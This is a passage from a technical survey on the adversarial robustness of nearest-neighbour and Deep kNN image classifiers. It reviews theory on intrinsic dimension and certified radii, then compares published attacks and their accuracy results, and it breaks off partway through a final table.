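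The number of examples 1-NN needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface and doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Sitawarin and Wagner estimated a local dimension of about 13 for MNIST in pixel space. At that dimension, halving the spacing between images takes about 8,000 times as many images. Nobody knows whether 60,000 digits are dense enough to satisfy the condition.

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell first tried transferred attacks. BIM examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy, but nearest neighbours still labelled 78% of them correctly. That figure can't measure robustness to direct attacks, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on those. They then fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier with a direct attack, which moved each image away from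 neighbours of the true class and towards the others. The resulting images had begun to look like the wrong digit, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say the network was arguably mistaken to keep its original label.

Robustness also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, no single decision boundary can be the most robust in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A neighbour search with Euclidean distance gives guarantees in ℓ2, which cover only small ℓ∞ changes. On MNIST, a guarantee for ℓ2 changes below 1 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 1/28, or 0.036 per pixel.

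Haldar, Xing and Song continue this argument for networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024). They distinguish attacks along the data surface, which people can see, from attacks off it, which people can't. They attribute the second kind to the gap between the dimensions of the data and the input space. Their proofs concern two-layer networks and don't extend the guarantees for nearest neighbours.

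### Local intrinsic dimension

The dimension of the data also appears in a more pessimistic result. Local intrinsic dimension, or LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If *F*(*r*) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance *r* of *x*, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

For data spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, and the LID is 2. In general, doubling a small radius multiplies the number by about 2<sup>LID</sup>.

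*The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that an attacker can make a point's *k*-th nearest neighbour its nearest with an amount of noise that, in expectation, shrinks as the LID rises. By a rough calculation, the *k*-th neighbour is about *k*<sup>1/LID</sup> times as far away as the first, so when the LID is high, all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance and a small move can reorder them. The table takes *k* = 75 and assumes that the first and 75th neighbours lie at right angles as seen from the input, which is more realistic in high dimensions than in low ones.

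| LID | Distance to the 75th neighbour, relative to the first | Share of the way to the 75th before it becomes nearer than the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 | 49% |
| 13 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.04 | 4% |

The original result is asymptotic, so it describes very large samples. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (2020) gives the exact distribution for a fixed sample size and finds a similar dependence on LID. It also makes clear that the result measures perturbation relative to distance. If all the neighbours are far away, 4% of the distance may still be a visible change.

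The theorem also concerns the order of neighbours, not their labels. If the first and 75th neighbours are both 3s, swapping them doesn't change the vote. To change a vote among 75 neighbours, an attacker generally has to bring many examples of another class into that group. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues accordingly frame the question as one of retrieval, where the order of the results matters, in *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (2021).

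This is consistent with the Voronoi argument. Nearest neighbours can tolerate any number of extra pixels as long as the data vary in few ways. When the data vary in many ways, the examples are too sparse to cover the surface, and the neighbours' distances are too similar for their order to be stable.

### Large *k* and the pixel-space result

For 1-NN on pixels, one can compute the smallest successful perturbation exactly. The attacker has to enter the Voronoi cell of some wrong-class example *w*, which means getting closer to *w* than to every other training example *z*:

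$$\|x+\delta-w\|_2^2\le\|x+\delta-z\|_2^2$$

The squared terms in δ cancel, leaving a linear condition for each *z*. Finding the shortest δ that meets all the conditions is a quadratic programme, a standard optimisation problem. For MNIST, each programme has 59,999 conditions and there are about 54,000 wrong-class examples to try, which takes a lot of computation but is possible.

With *k* = 75, each region where the neighbours stay the same corresponds to a set of 75 examples, not one. There are about 10<sup>249</sup> such sets in MNIST. Most are never the 75 nearest neighbours of any point, but there is no known efficient way to find the ones that are. In a hidden layer even *k* = 1 is hard, because the conditions are no longer linear in the change to the input.

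A guarantee is still possible for large *k*. With *k* = 75, the right class keeps its majority as long as its 38th-nearest example is closer than the 38th-nearest example of all other classes combined. Each distance can change by at most *L*‖δ‖₂, so the earlier argument applies with their difference as the margin. This bound, like the one for a single neighbour, may be far below the true minimum.

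Experimenters therefore usually rely on heuristic attacks. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner tested one on MNIST. They replaced the vote with a smooth approximation and used gradient descent to search for small perturbations that change the label. In pixel space, with *k* = 75, kNN had a standard accuracy of 94.57%, and the attack needed a mean ℓ2 change of 3.14 to change its prediction. Accuracy was 76.75% when perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 2, and 55.79% when the limit was 3. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the predictions of their ordinary network with a mean ℓ2 change of 1.47.

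A change of 3.14 is large, since Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found that effective attacks of size 3 on images of the digit 1 already left people unsure of the true class. Despite this robustness, pixel-space kNN makes more than four times as many errors as the network on unmodified digits. Sitawarin and Wagner note that kNN has low accuracy on most real-world datasets, so they moved the search into a network's representations.

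The figure of 3.14 is only an upper estimate, like any result of an attack, and Sitawarin and Wagner think their search probably missed smaller perturbations. In a separate test of 1-NN on the first layer of a network with *L* = 1, the attack needed a mean change of 1.82 and the guarantee averaged 0.86, so the true average lay between the two.

### From pixels to representations

The theorems on plain kNN apply to a hidden layer if one measures the perturbation there. But the attacker's budget limits how much the input can change, and an input change of size ε can change the representation by up to *L*ε. A robustness radius of *r* in the layer therefore guarantees a radius of only *r*/*L* in the input.

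A large *L* isn't harmful by itself. If a layer multiplies every distance by 10, both *m* and *L* grow tenfold and the guarantee stays the same. The guarantee weakens when a network stretches the attacker's direction more than it stretches the distance between classes. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on the training images and does nothing directly to prevent this.

The Voronoi argument may also fail in hidden layers. It works in pixel space because perturbations mostly leave the data surface at right angles, and the cells are long in that direction. The network may turn the same perturbation into a movement along the surface of representations, towards another class. The cells are narrow along this surface, and dense training data offer no protection against such a movement.

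The statistical assumptions are also less likely to hold in a hidden layer. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. This holds for the images, but the network's weights are fitted only to the training images, so the training and test representations may be distributed differently. A layer can also place images of different classes close together, which makes their labels uncertain given the representation even if the pixels determined them.

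Training groups images of the same class, which should lower LID in the hidden layers and make nearest neighbours there harder to fool. Sitawarin and Wagner found lower LID but less robustness in the third convolutional layer of an ordinary MNIST network. Average LID was 8.5 in that layer, against 12.9 for the pixels. Under the same kind of attack and with the same *k*, the mean perturbation that fooled the vote was 2.11 in that layer, against 3.14 in pixel space. Standard accuracy was about four points higher in the layer.

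## Does the vote survive an attack?

DkNN resisted the first attacks tried on it much better than the network alone did. But most of those attacks targeted the network's output, and between 2019 and 2021 three groups of researchers developed attacks on the vote itself. These removed most or all of DkNN's advantage.

### Attacks aimed at the network

Papernot and McDaniel began with transferred attacks. They computed adversarial images against the network with FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, then gave the same images to DkNN. FGSM and BIM had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. The table shows adversarial accuracy.

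| Dataset | Attack | Bare network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN did better than the network in all nine comparisons. Papernot and McDaniel credit the early layers, where an attacked image often still has neighbours from its true class. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the attack. DkNN recovered the right label for most Carlini-Wagner images, but it mislabelled more than 80% of the BIM images on every dataset.

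The Carlini-Wagner attack is the least informative test of the vote. Papernot and McDaniel used its basic setting, so its images had probably only just crossed the network's decision boundary. On GTSRB, these images had fewer neighbours with the network's wrong label than images from the other attacks did. BIM took 100 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, enough to reach the perturbation limit four times over, and it kept increasing the network's error after the label had changed. Papernot and McDaniel suspected that BIM images take on some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why they often fool other networks. Testing DkNN only with the Carlini-Wagner attack would have overstated its robustness, since its accuracy on attacked MNIST digits was 94.4% under that attack but 16.8% under BIM.

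### The guide-image attack

Papernot and McDaniel also tried a direct attack, adapted from a method by Sabour and colleagues. The attacker knows the training set and picks a guide image, *g*. This is the image from another class whose first-layer representation is closest to that of the input *x*. The attacker then looks for an allowed perturbation that makes the two representations match:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|f_1(g)-f_1(x+\delta)\|_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

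Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so if two images matched exactly in the first layer, they would have the same representation and the same neighbours in every later layer.

The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST inputs at ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN inputs at ε = 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that these successes did not count fully against DkNN, because the images that fooled it were ambiguous or had visibly turned into the wrong digit. They also questioned the usual definition of robustness, arguing that a classifier should not have to keep its label for every image within the perturbation budget if some of those images would change a person's answer too.

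The point about budgets is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence that DkNN is robust, because BIM lowered accuracy much further with a smaller budget, even though it did not target the vote. On MNIST, BIM left DkNN with 16.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.25, whereas the guide-image attack left roughly 80% at 0.3. On SVHN, BIM left 17.9% at 0.05, and the guide-image attack left roughly 30% at 0.1. An attacker who knows the training set can always use BIM instead, so a direct attack that does worse than BIM must be failing to find adversarial images that exist.

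The digits may also have changed because of how the attack works. The first layer of the MNIST network has 12,544 activations, while the image has 784 pixels. To match the guide image's activations there, the attacker more or less has to redraw the guide. A successful attack will therefore tend to produce an image that looks like the guide, whichever classifier it targets.

### A gradient for the vote

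In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner pointed out that the guide-image attack imposes a stricter condition than necessary. An attacker only has to give the input enough neighbours with a wrong label, no matter which training examples they are.

An adversarial image is hard to find because the vote has no useful gradient. A training example at distance *d* from the input has a full vote if *d* is at most η, the distance to the input's *k*-th nearest neighbour, and no vote otherwise. The vote doesn't change as *d* approaches η, so its gradient can't guide a search towards that threshold.

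Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this hard threshold with a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(d-\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(d-\eta)}}$$

They set α, which controls the steepness, to 4. The curve's value is close to 0 for an example well inside the threshold, 0.5 for one exactly on it and close to 1 for one far outside. If the threshold η is 1, the curve's slope is about 0.96 at a distance of 1.1 but only 0.07 at 2. The search therefore gives almost 14 times as much weight to an example just outside the neighbourhood as to one that it has little chance of bringing in.

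To attack DkNN, they added up these terms over all layers λ and a chosen set of *m* guide examples $x_i$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda} w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big) \quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a guide of the wrong class, which the search pulls inside the threshold, and −1 for a guide of the right class, which it pushes out. In the DkNN experiments, the guides were the 75 training examples of one wrong class that were closest to the input in the first layer. Updating the threshold would require a new neighbour search at every step, so Sitawarin and Wagner fixed it at the average distance from a training example to its *k*-th neighbour. The formula is now smooth enough for the gradient to pass back through the network to the pixels.

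They rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the original network design and *k* = 75, and compared their attack with the guide-image attack. In the middle pair of rows below, both attacks were meant to keep the perturbation's ℓ2 norm under about 3.48. In the last pair, large perturbations were penalised but not capped.

| Limit on the perturbation | Attack | DkNN accuracy | Mean ℓ2 change when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
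| ℓ∞ at most 0.2 | Guide image | 88.91% | 2.66 |
| | Sigmoid | 17.44% | 3.48 |
| ℓ2 at most about 3.48 | Guide image | 50.04% | 3.44 |
| | Sigmoid | 0.59% | 3.38 |
| ℓ2 penalty only | Guide image | 16.02% | 3.46 |
| | Sigmoid | 0.00% | 2.16 |

As Sitawarin and Wagner raised the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy under the sigmoid attack fell further, reaching zero at 0.3. It fell much more slowly under the guide-image attack. They made little effort to tune their method, choosing the guides arbitrarily and checking for success only three times in 400 steps.

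Even a very crude attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to 13.13%. It moves the input in a straight line towards the average image of the nearest other class until the label changes, with five steps of binary search to find the stopping point. Its perturbations were larger, with a mean ℓ2 norm of 4.41, and easier to see.

The sigmoid attack also weakens the claim that fooling DkNN requires changing what the image means. Its ℓ∞ perturbations usually spread over the whole picture and left the digit recognisable. Some ℓ2 perturbations edited the digit itself, for instance by thinning the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5, and a few attacked 4s had closed tops that made them look like 9s. Such edits account for some of the attack's successes, but they cannot explain the fall in accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%.

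### Outvoting the first layer

Sitawarin and Wagner's examples show that an attacker can fool DkNN without making an image resemble the wrong class at every layer, contrary to the assumption behind the original argument for the method. For an image of a 6, the five nearest neighbours in each of the four layers were all 6s before the attack. After a successful attack, the first layer's neighbours were generally still 6s, but most of those in the later layers were 5s, including almost all of those in the last layer.

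DkNN adds up the votes from all layers, so the other layers can outvote the first. With *k* = 75, four layers supply 300 votes. Suppose the first layer gives all 75 of its votes to the true class and the last layer gives all 75 of its votes to one wrong class. These cancel out, and the attacker needs 76 of the 150 votes in the two middle layers to win. If even one of the first layer's neighbours belongs to another class, the attacker needs fewer.

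An attack can also easily change the last layer's votes, because that layer's activations are the scores the softmax uses to pick a label. If an attack pushes the network firmly towards a wrong label, it usually also moves the image's last-layer activations close to those of training examples with that label. This is probably why BIM did so much damage to DkNN without any information about DkNN's neighbours.

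### The 2020 attack

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner found that their first attack had often settled for perturbations much larger than necessary. They changed its objective and the way it searches. For plain kNN, the new objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big\{w_i\big(\|x_i-(x+\delta)\|_2^2-\eta^2\big)+\Delta,\;0\big\}+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

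where Δ is a tiny constant, such as 0.00001, that prevents ties. The function max{·, 0}, known as ReLU, replaces the sigmoid. A wrong-class guide adds to the total only while it is outside the threshold, and a right-class guide only while it is inside. Once a guide is on the desired side, its term is exactly zero and the search can concentrate on shrinking the perturbation. The ReLU also avoids numerical problems that the sigmoid's exponential causes when Euclidean distances are large.

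The first attack fixed its guides and threshold at the start. But as the attack alters the image, the image's *k*-th neighbour changes, and right-class examples that were far away may become some of its nearest neighbours. The new attack therefore recomputes the guides and threshold at regular intervals, every 20 steps in the plain kNN experiments. It also takes half of its guides from the right class, so that the search moves the image away from those examples as well as towards examples from the wrong class.

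The new attack also searches from several starting points, because a search from the original image sometimes gets stuck before it finds any adversarial example. It runs once from the original image and then from nearby training examples that the classifier assigns to other classes. Those later runs start with a label that is wrong for the original image, and the penalty on ‖δ‖ pulls the input back towards that image. The attack keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

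For plain kNN with *k* = 1, Sitawarin and Wagner compared their attacks with the true minimum perturbation, which they calculated with an exact method by Yang and colleagues. They used 3s and 5s from MNIST, with 1,000 training images of each. The running times are approximate.

| *k* | Method | Mean ℓ2 change | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yang and colleagues, exact | 2.48 | 30 hours |
| | 2019 attack | 3.43 | 1 minute |
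| | 2020 attack | 2.75 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 2.99 | 11 hours |
| | 2019 attack | 3.91 | 1 minute |
| | 2020 attack | 2.97 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 3.25 | 44 hours |
| | 2019 attack | 3.98 | 1 minute |
| | 2020 attack | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

At *k* = 1, the 2019 attack overestimated the smallest perturbation needed by 39% and the 2020 attack by 11%. For larger *k*, the exact method takes too long, so nobody knows how far either attack is from the minimum. The 2020 attack found slightly smaller perturbations than the approximate method, which considers only a limited number of nearby regions, and took a tiny fraction of the time.

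Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked classifiers trained on all of MNIST. For each classifier, they took the first 100 test images that it labelled correctly and measured the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool it. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the bare network.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network | 98.78% | – | – | 1.40 |
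| Plain kNN on pixels, *k* = 5 | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 | – |
| DkNN, four layers, *k* = 75 | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| One-layer readout, *k* = 5 | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |

The new attack fooled every classifier on all 100 images, while the old one had failed on 3% of images for plain kNN and 6% for the one-layer readout. Fooling DkNN still took a 26% larger change than fooling the bare network, and fooling the one-layer readout took a 9% larger change. These gaps are hard to interpret because a better attack on the vote could shrink them further. None of the neighbour classifiers built on an ordinary network did as well as an adversarially trained network with no vote.

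The ranking even changed with the attack. Under the 2019 attack, the one-layer readout looks slightly more robust than DkNN, but under the 2020 attack it is clearly less robust. The searches on combined representations by Dubey and colleagues did even worse, with a mean change that fell from 2.01, well above the bare network's figure, to 1.26, below it.

These experiments cover only ℓ2 perturbations of MNIST digits. Sitawarin and Wagner say that gradient methods generally work poorly for finding the smallest ℓ∞ change, so they did not test whether the new attack also improves on the 17.44% from 2019.

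### AdvKnn and an imitation of the vote

Li and colleagues also avoided the hard threshold, but they trained a small network to imitate the vote instead of smoothing it, and then attacked the imitation. Their attack, AdvKNN, attaches a single fully connected layer to one of the hidden layers and trains it to predict how the labels are distributed among an input's *k* nearest neighbours. The added layer has ordinary gradients, so FGSM or BIM can attack it.

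They train the imitation on the whole distribution because the winning label leaves out information that DkNN uses. If 40 of an input's 75 neighbours are 3s and 35 are 8s, the label is 3, just as it would be if all 75 were 3s. But the first case adds a lead of only five votes to DkNN's total, and the second adds 75. An imitation trained only on labels would also learn much the same task as the original network. The main part of the training loss is therefore

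$$\sum_x\sum_c p_c(x)\,\log\frac{p_c(x)}{q_c(x)}$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the share of the neighbours with label *c* and $q_c(x)$ is the imitation's prediction of it. The loss is zero only if the two agree for every input. Li and colleagues add a conventional loss for the winning label, with a weight of 0.3.

They kept the attack settings from the 2018 experiments and attached the imitation to the third layer. The next table compares adversarial images computed against the original network with those computed against the imitation.

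| Dataset | Attack | One-layer readout: network attacked | One-layer readout: imitation attacked | DkNN: network attacked | DkNN: imitation attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 44.48% | 15.28% | 54.90% | 28.08% |
| | BIM | 2.14% | 1.03% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 23.59% | 16.37% | 28.60% | 19.94% |
| | BIM | 15.26% | 9.28% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
| FashionMNIST | FGSM | 23.23% | 11.87% | 31.65% | 24.65% |
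| | BIM | 5.82% | 7.54% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

The imitation made the attack stronger in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is BIM against the one-layer readout on FashionMNIST, where attacking the original network worked better. Training on the distribution as well as the label lowered DkNN's accuracy under BIM slightly on MNIST, from 6.49% to 5.97%, and more on SVHN, from 13.98% to 10.23%.

Li and colleagues report the same DkNN figures as the 2018 paper for attacks on the original network on MNIST and SVHN, although they had built their own version of DkNN. If they took these figures from the earlier paper, some of the apparent improvement could come from differences between the two networks. Their comparison with the sigmoid attack is also inexact, because they set their 5.71% (5.97% in their table) against Sitawarin and Wagner's 17.44% but used an ℓ∞ budget on MNIST of 0.25 instead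 of 0.2. The larger budget is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since they report a much smaller mean ℓ2 change, 1.49 against 3.48.

An imitation attached to the second layer also fooled a readout that used the third layer, so an attacker might succeed without knowing exactly which layer the vote uses.

### ASK-Attack

That possibility got a fuller test from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, who also moved the experiments from digits to photographs. ASK stands for adversarial soft kNN. Their attack finds the *K* training examples of each class closest to the input in a given layer and calculates the average similarity to each of these groups. The score of class *c* for a perturbed input *x′* is

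$$S_c=\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(x',z_{c,k})}{\tau}\right)$$

where $z_{c,k}$ is the *k*-th example of that class and sim is a measure of similarity in the layer, such as the cosine. The loss for true class *y* is then

$$L=-\log\frac{S_y}{\sum_c S_c}$$

The attack uses PGD to increase this loss, or a weighted sum of the losses if several layers vote.

The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. Suppose there are two classes, and an input has an average cosine of 0.80 with its neighbours in the right class and 0.77 with those in the wrong one. At τ = 0.03, the value used in most of the experiments, the right class has 73% of the total score. If the attack swaps the two averages, its share drops to 27%. At τ = 1, the same swap would only move the share from 50.7% to 49.3%, so the loss would barely change even though the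 swap could reverse the vote.

Unlike the sigmoid attack, this loss has no threshold to keep up to date, and it considers every wrong class instead of committing to one at the start. Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. With *C* classes, they show that

$$\mathrm{MI}\ge -L+\log(C-1)$$

where MI is the mutual information between the perturbed input and its right-class neighbours, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. This is a better argument for a defence than for an attack. A low loss guarantees that the mutual information is high, but a high loss only lowers the guarantee, and the mutual information itself may stay where it was. The case for the attack rests on the experiments.

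They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Both networks had undergone adversarial training, which makes them harder to attack than those in the MNIST experiments. The table gives the accuracy of a vote with *K* = 5 and cosine similarity under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Convolutional blocks that vote | 2019 sigmoid attack | AdvKNN | ASK-Attack |
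|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Third | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| | Fourth | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| | Both | 54.85% | 54.1% | 41.0% |
| Imagenette | Third | 51.4% | 58.8% | 34.4% |
| | Fourth | 56.5% | 44.9% | 26.7% |
| | Both | 58.4% | 50.5% | 34.5% |

ASK-Attack beat both earlier methods in every row by at least 13 points and was about 20 times faster. But the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Each attack ran for 20 steps, while Sitawarin and Wagner had originally run theirs for 400 and repeated the search to tune its penalty on ℓ2 changes. Wang and colleagues also left out the 2020 attack, whose updated guides and wrong-class starting points were meant to fix weaknesses in the version they tested.

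The vote kept some advantage over the network that supplied its representations. Under PGD with the same budget, the CIFAR-10 network had 31.65% accuracy. The two-block vote was about 22 points more accurate than that under AdvKNN, but only about 9 points more accurate under ASK-Attack. On Imagenette, the lead shrank from about 31 points to about 15. The remaining lead might be real robustness, or it might disappear under a stronger attack.

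Adding more layers to the vote did not improve accuracy under attack. With all five blocks of the CIFAR-10 network voting, accuracy under ASK-Attack was 40.1%, about the same as the 41.0% with two. This is evidence against the original idea that each additional layer makes an attacker's task harder.

Keeping the voting layers secret helped only a little, because an attacker could target both candidate blocks at once. When the fourth block voted, accuracy was 55.2% if the attacker targeted only the third block, 36.7% if the attacker targeted only the fourth, and 37.1% if the attacker targeted both. When the third block voted, targeting both blocks reduced accuracy to 38.6%, compared with 35.1% for targeting the third alone. Hiding the number of neighbours was no better protection. With both blocks voting and 75 neighbours in each, an attack designed for 15 neighbours still reduced accuracy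 to 46.8%, compared with 40.8% for one designed for 75.

The images that survived ASK-Attack tended to have neighbours that nearly all shared one label, which fits the margin argument. Wang and colleagues checked the 50 nearest neighbours of each unaltered image. All 50 had the same label for 86.89% of the images that survived the attack, but for only 22.91% of those that did not.

They also attacked plain kNN on MNIST pixels, which had seemed unusually resistant to ℓ∞ attacks. In 2019, it kept 85.14% accuracy at *k* = 75 under Sitawarin and Wagner's sigmoid attack with a budget of 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that ℓ∞ perturbations were a poor match for Euclidean distance. ASK-Attack reduced accuracy to 76.42% at *K* = 5 with a smaller budget of 40/255, or about 0.16. The different numbers of neighbours prevent an exact comparison, but kNN probably seemed more resistant in 2019 partly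 because the earlier attack was weak.

### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

An attack can fail because its search was poor, even when an adversarial example exists. Neighbour votes are especially prone to looking more robust than they are because they give standard attacks no gradient to follow, a problem that researchers call gradient obfuscation. Sitawarin and Wagner regard the searches that got stuck on neighbour classifiers as a mild case of it, and warn that every such defence they tested "can appear falsely robust" under a weaker attack.

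Simple checks could have caught some of the misleading results. A direct attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one with the same budget, but the guide-image attack did not. Accuracy should also fall to zero, or to the level of guessing, once the budget is large enough to erase the image. If it doesn't, the attack is flawed. For plain kNN with *k* = 1, the attack can also be compared with the exact smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. No such comparison is available for a vote on hidden layers, so even the best attacks give only upper bounds on DkNN's true adversarial accuracy.

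Many other defences have the same problem. *NCCR* (2025), a paper on measuring the robustness of networks, observes that carefully designed adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, have breached most defences. No attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to be designed specifically for votes on hidden layers, so a new version of DkNN would still have to withstand the attacks of 2020 and 2021.

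## How do standard and adversarial accuracy change from layer to layer?

In an ordinarily trained network, a kNN classifier applied to deeper layers is more accurate on unaltered images but less accurate on images altered to fool the network's output. Part of this decline comes from the choice of attack, because an attack on the output disrupts the layers near the output most. Experiments have only partly established how much of the decline remains when each layer is attacked directly.

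### The layer curves of 2021

In *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, Wang and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with standard training and attached a separate kNN classifier to each of its five convolutional blocks. They tested each classifier on clean images and on the same images after ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Standard accuracy rose with each block, while adversarial accuracy dropped steeply.

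They plot the five readouts as curves and give exact figures for the third and fourth blocks voting together. This vote had a standard accuracy of 91.78% and an adversarial accuracy of 0.06%. The network's own output also scored 0.06% under the attack, so the vote gave no protection. On MNIST, with a budget of 80/255, the second and third convolutional layers together had a standard accuracy of 98.78% and an adversarial accuracy of 0.06%.

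The MNIST figure is far below the 16.8% that Papernot and McDaniel measured for DkNN under BIM, a very similar attack. Their budget was smaller (0.25 instead of about 0.31), and their vote included the first layer. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

To express the trade-off in one number, Wang and colleagues use the harmonic mean of standard accuracy (SA) and adversarial accuracy (AA):

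$$\mathrm{HM}=\frac{2\cdot \mathrm{SA}\cdot \mathrm{AA}}{\mathrm{SA}+\mathrm{AA}}$$

The harmonic mean of standard and adversarial accuracy stays close to the smaller of the two. For the two-block vote on CIFAR-10 it is 0.12%, whereas the ordinary average would be a misleading 46%.

The 0.06% figure reflects the fourth block more than the third. Each block has the same number of votes, so if all the fourth block's neighbours have the same wrong label, the third block can at best force a tie. A readout on the third block alone might therefore do considerably better than 0.06%.

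The attack is a more serious limitation of the experiment. PGD here raises the loss at the network's output, and that loss has no term for neighbours or hidden layers, so all five readouts face a transferred attack. Earlier blocks are further from the attack's target, so the experiment confounds a readout's depth with its distance from that target.

The result of 0.06% for the deeper blocks is reliable, because a direct attack could hardly reduce it. The scores of the early blocks are only upper bounds, and a direct attack might reduce them a great deal. The true decline with depth could therefore be much gentler than measured, or there might be no decline at all.

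### Neighbour labels in successive layers

The neighbours' labels show the same trend in more detail. Papernot and McDaniel counted how many different labels appeared among the 75 nearest neighbours of traffic-sign images in each layer. The number fell towards the output for both unaltered and attacked images, even though the network mislabelled the attacked ones. In the early layers, the number was higher for attacked images than for unaltered ones. These attacks again targeted the output, so they were not specifically designed to disturb the early layers.

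The attacked image of a 6 that Sitawarin and Wagner examined in 2019 is better evidence on this point. The sigmoid attack targeted all four layers, yet the image's nearest neighbours in the first layer were still mostly 6s, while those in the last layer were now 5s.

That suggests the first layer is harder to change, but not how much harder, because the attack could succeed without changing that layer. The illustration also covers only one digit, with five neighbours per layer.

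### Certificates, which involve no attack

Measuring robustness without an attack is one way to avoid the problem of the attack's target. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner calculated the radius that the margin guarantees for 1-NN, called the certified radius, at several depths of one network.

Their network was an autoencoder for MNIST, which squeezes an image into a short vector, called the bottleneck, and then tries to rebuild the image from it. They constrained the encoder so that it could not stretch distances, which makes the certified radius half the margin. The training loss for an image was

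$$\text{loss}=E-\min(D^2,\,T)$$

where *E* is the squared error of the rebuilt image and *D* is the distance in the bottleneck between the image and the nearest image of another class in the same training batch. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second rewards separation between classes, up to a threshold *T*.

| Where 1-NN searches | Standard accuracy | Mean certified radius | Images certified below 0.5 | Images certified below 1 |
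|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 96.83% | 0.957 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.01% | 0.858 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.23% | 0.782 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 0.430 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck | 97.52% | 0.391 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

Standard accuracy rises and the certified radius falls from each layer to the next, as in the curves for VGG16. From the input to the bottleneck, 1-NN gains only 0.69 percentage points of accuracy but loses 59% of its mean certified radius. Most of this drop in radius occurs between the second and third layers. The radius is smallest in the bottleneck, even though the training loss explicitly pushes the classes apart there.

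But a smaller certificate doesn't necessarily mean less robustness. Sitawarin and Wagner attribute the decline to the network's tendency to shrink distances, which also shrinks the margin. Suppose a layer halves every distance. A margin of 2 becomes 1, and the certified radius falls from 1 to 0.5. But a change to the input also moves the representation only half as far, so an attacker has to change the input by the same amount as before. The certified radius still falls because it is calculated as if the layer passed on every perturbation at full size.

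Actual robustness would fall only if the network shrank the distances between classes more than it shrank the attacker's perturbation. We can't tell from the certificates whether this happens. Attacks on each layer could help, because they give upper estimates of robustness to compare with the certificates' lower bounds, but Sitawarin and Wagner report such an attack only for the first layer.

### Direct attacks at different depths

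Sitawarin and Wagner directly attacked *k*-nearest-neighbour classifiers on pixel space and on the third convolutional layer of an ordinary MNIST network, both with *k* = 75, so the two can be compared at several attack budgets.

| Largest ℓ2 change allowed | Pixel space | Third convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 98.70% |
| 1 | 89.07% | 91.03% |
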